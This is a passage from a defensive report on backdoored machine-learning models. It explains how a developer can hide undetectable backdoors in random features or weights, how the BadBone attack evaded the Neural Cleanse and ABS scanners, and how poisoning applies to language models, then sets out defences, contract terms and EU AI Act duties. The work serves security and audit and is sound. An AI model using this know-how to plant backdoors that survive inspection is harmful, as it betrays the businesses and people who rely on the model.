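The vectors $g_i$ and offsets $b_i$ are random and stay fixed, while training sets the weights $w_i$. A dishonest developer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $k$ to an input shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. For example, the cosine of 0.1 turns is 0.81, and the cosine of 0.6 turns is −0.81. The sum therefore changes sign too, and the model returns the opposite label.

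An inspector could not efficiently tell the vectors from ordinary random ones without solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The developer can follow the agreed training method on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, so an audit of the data and the code would miss the backdoor.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a similar proof for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which set negative values to zero. The proof relies on sparse PCA being hard to solve. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates and along which random data vary slightly more than expected.

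In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the Fourier version of the attack using only two standard Python libraries. Their statistical tests found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models. They did not try to reproduce the lattice argument, so the guarantee still depends on the original proof.

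The Fourier backdoor has two weaknesses for the attacker. Anyone who sees an input both with and without the edit can subtract one from the other to obtain the key. An outsider without the key can also efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the backdoor provides, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The backdoor therefore gives the developer little power that other attackers lack.

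### Extensions to larger networks

Later work has moved closer to the models that businesses use. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on a method of disguising programs that is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer is random and fixed. In their work, the developer has a secret vector that can be added to any input with almost no change in the output, and even unlimited computing power would barely help an inspector tell the model from a clean one. But the developer must add the same vector every time, and so has little control over what the altered input looks like.

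In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) add a faint pattern to the weights of a trained image classifier and cover it with random noise. They change only the fully connected layers, which turn the image's feature vector into a label. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the architecture, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from one with only the noise added is as hard as sparse PCA.

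Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noisy model is an artificial standard, because ordinary training would not produce it. This matters in practice because a business that could get the original classifier would only need to compare the two files, and it might reject a model that had lost eight points of accuracy. Eggen and colleagues' own attack amplifies a direction the network already uses to separate two classes. They conjecture that it is undetectable but have no proof.

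| Backdoor | Models covered | Inspector's access | Why inspection should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
| Fourier features | One hidden layer of cosines | Full | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU | One hidden layer | Full | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer | Full | The weights have almost the same distribution |
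| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Full | Sparse PCA is hard, compared with a noisy reference model |
| Eggen and colleagues | Two kinds of image classifier | Full | Conjecture |

Nobody seems to have published a full-access version for GNNs as of late 2026. The method of Choudhary and colleagues looks easiest to adapt, because many graph classifiers also end in fully connected layers that receive one vector per graph. Those layers could probably hide the pattern just as well. The trigger would be harder to make, because an attacker can adjust every pixel of an image slightly but would have to add whole nodes and edges to a graph to move its vector in the right direction. GTA's generator already does something like this, so combining the two attacks seems feasible.

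A supplier who contributes only training data has much less room to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted solely through the labels of poisoned examples cannot have cryptographic protection. If training can learn the attacker's rule from a set of labelled examples, a defender with an equally large set can learn it the same way. In tests on four language models, the attacker and the defender could both learn a simple secret rule, and neither could learn a cryptographically hard one. However, the proof concerns working out the rule, and it assumes that the defender has examples labelled by whether they contain the trigger, which a business that doesn't suspect an attack won't have.

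### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reply that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. The defender runs the model on random inputs instead of the input that the attacker prepared.

Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but gets some sums wrong, including 20 + 30. The defender picks a random number, say 57, and asks for 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. The defender then asks for 77 + 73 and gets 50. The program never receives 20 + 30. If it gets most sums right, repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

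The same approach works for a model if the true labels follow a simple enough rule. If a score depends linearly on the features, the defender can pick two random points on a line through the customer's input. Suppose the model returns 7 at a distance of 3 from the input and 11 at a distance of 5. The score rises by 2 per unit, so it should be 1 at the input itself. The defender repeats this on other lines and takes the median of the results. The researchers give a similar method for low-degree polynomials.

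For yes-or-no labels, the method uses the fact that any function of features coded as 1 and −1 is a sum of products of features, each multiplied by a coefficient. It requires every nonzero coefficient to be at least $\tau$ in absolute value. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries the model to find which products matter, and the defender then estimates their coefficients from trusted labelled data. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of products, so the developer has no influence over the result.

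This guarantee requires all combinations of features to be equally likely. It also requires the true labels to be very close to such a function and the model to be very accurate:

$$\text{error rate} \le \left(\frac{\tau}{12}\right)^2$$

Since $\tau$ cannot exceed 1 for yes-or-no labels, the model may be wrong at most 0.7% of the time. The tax model is wrong 10% of the time, so it would not qualify.

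Fraud and malware graphs are even further from meeting these conditions. If the features record which nodes are linked, "equally likely" means that each pair of nodes has an edge with probability one half, independently of the other pairs, which is far from true of real call graphs and payment networks.

The accuracy requirement is also far stricter for graphs. A graph's label should not depend on how its nodes are numbered, so the coefficient for an edge must be the same for every pair of nodes. The average Twitter graph in the 2020 experiments has 1,953 pairs. The squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, so each pair's coefficient can be at most 0.023. To meet the requirement, the model could make no more than about four errors per million graphs, whereas the clean Twitter classifier was wrong 29% of the time.

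The linear method does not suit these tasks either, because a business that expected a linear rule to describe fraud would have little reason to buy a GNN. The researchers also assume that the attacker cannot influence the true data, but fraudsters change their behaviour in response to the classifier. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models in the future.

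The 2022 paper offers a simpler remedy, averaging the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. Like the vote in GraphProt, this helps only against small triggers. If a dishonest developer expects this defense, they can make the model give the wrong answer for all the noisy copies too.

### Checking whether a hosted model has changed

An attacker can tamper with a model that was sound at delivery. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Graph Neural Networks in MLaaS*, consider an owner who trains a GNN and uploads it to a cloud service. An intruder or an employee of the service could then alter a few bits of the model's weights or replace the whole file with a poisoned model.

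The owner can't compute a checksum of the model running on the server, so its predictions serve as a fingerprint instead. Before uploading the model, the verifier chooses nodes whose predictions are especially sensitive to changes in the weights, and records those predictions. If the service accepts new graphs, the verifier can also design such nodes. Later, the verifier queries the hosted model about these nodes, and any different answer shows that someone has changed the model. The choice of nodes is partly random, so that an attacker cannot easily recognise the test queries and answer only those correctly. The method detected all five attacks in the experiments and was two to four times as efficient as simpler tests.

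This check does not detect a backdoor that was present at delivery, because the recorded answers would come from the backdoored model itself. Wu and colleagues exclude attacks during training from their study and say that an owner can easily check for them by downloading the trained model and validating it. The work on undetectable backdoors shows that this is too optimistic.

### Malicious files and malicious behaviour

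Public reports of "malicious models" often concern the file rather than the model's learned behaviour. Many models come as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when someone opens it. An attacker can use such a file to take over the computer that loads it, even if the model inside works perfectly. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites research by the security company JFrog, which in 2024 reported malicious pickle files on public model hubs. Scanners can look for harmful code in these files, and the safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only data, but neither protects against a backdoor in the weights.

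*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a backdoor in the weights can pass a scan. Yang, Wen and colleagues altered pre-trained image models so that the backdoor worked only after a business had adapted the model with a prompt. The attacker repeatedly trains a prompt as the business would, then adjusts the model so that the trigger works with that prompt. In one test before adaptation, the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time, the same as on a clean model. After adaptation, one model assigned 98.66% of CIFAR-10 images with the trigger to the target class.

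Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that the scanners Neural Cleanse and ABS rated all six poisoned models as clean. A third scanner, MNTD, flagged the larger models with high probability but missed most of the smaller ones. One method for removing backdoors suppressed the attack but left the model too inaccurate to use. A business should therefore also test the adapted model, though it is unclear how well these scanners would work at that stage.

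Help Net Security adds that security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems. Neither BadBone nor the malicious files are evidence that anyone has used a backdoored graph classifier against a real business. Such an attack could easily go unnoticed, since the victim would see only a few wrong decisions by a model known to make mistakes.

### What to require from a developer

The most useful thing a business can ask for is the training data, together with the code and settings. It can then apply defences such as DShield or retrain the model itself. Retraining is often cheap because many graph classifiers are small and the developer's fee mainly covers expertise. To prevent a backdoor in the random numbers used for training, the business should supply them itself after the developer has committed to the data and code. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also suggest that the developer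 could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training. This takes much more computing than the training alone, and it does not help if the business relies on the developer to choose the method.

Like a hash, a digital signature on the weights can't show that the model is safe, but it lets the business prove later which company released the file and which version it received. The business should also hold back validation data, as in *BadNets*, to catch clumsy attacks that cause a large drop in accuracy.

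A second model from another source is one of the few measures that can stop a backdoor nobody can detect. Suppose the tax authority buys two models that are each 90% accurate and make their mistakes independently. For 9% of all returns, the first model would approve the return and the second would flag it. If auditors examined these as well as the returns the first model flags, they would see about 90% of the evaders who used Eve's service, provided the edits didn't affect the second model. This estimate is optimistic because real models tend to make some of the same mistakes. Two models trained on the same poisoned data could also share a backdoor.

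Random checks don't depend on any model. If 100 evaders' returns had been approved, auditors who examined a random 1% of approved returns would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them. Random checks would also work against a secret list of favoured people.

The business may never be able to prove that a model has a backdoor, so a contract that makes the developer liable only for a proven one would be worth little. Tying liability to results, such as losses from wrongly approved cases above an agreed rate, would be better. The business should also keep every input it receives. With a Fourier backdoor, an original return and its edited version would reveal the key, which investigators could then use to demonstrate the backdoor on other returns.

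### Official guidance and the EU AI Act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers backdoor poisoning and direct tampering with models in its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning, NIST AI 100-2. The report provides common terms and describes possible defences, but following it is voluntary.

The legal duties in the EU's AI Act apply mainly to systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate protection against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with its suppliers about the information, technical access and help they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, so the publisher of a free molecule encoder would usually be exempt.

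The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Most fraud detectors will fall outside these rules. The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Under its recitals, systems for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement systems either. Components used only for cybersecurity are not safety components, which probably excludes most malware classifiers. A bank that used one graph classifier both to detect fraud and to decide on loans would have to comply, but a bank that used it only for fraud would have to negotiate the access and information described in Article 25 itself.
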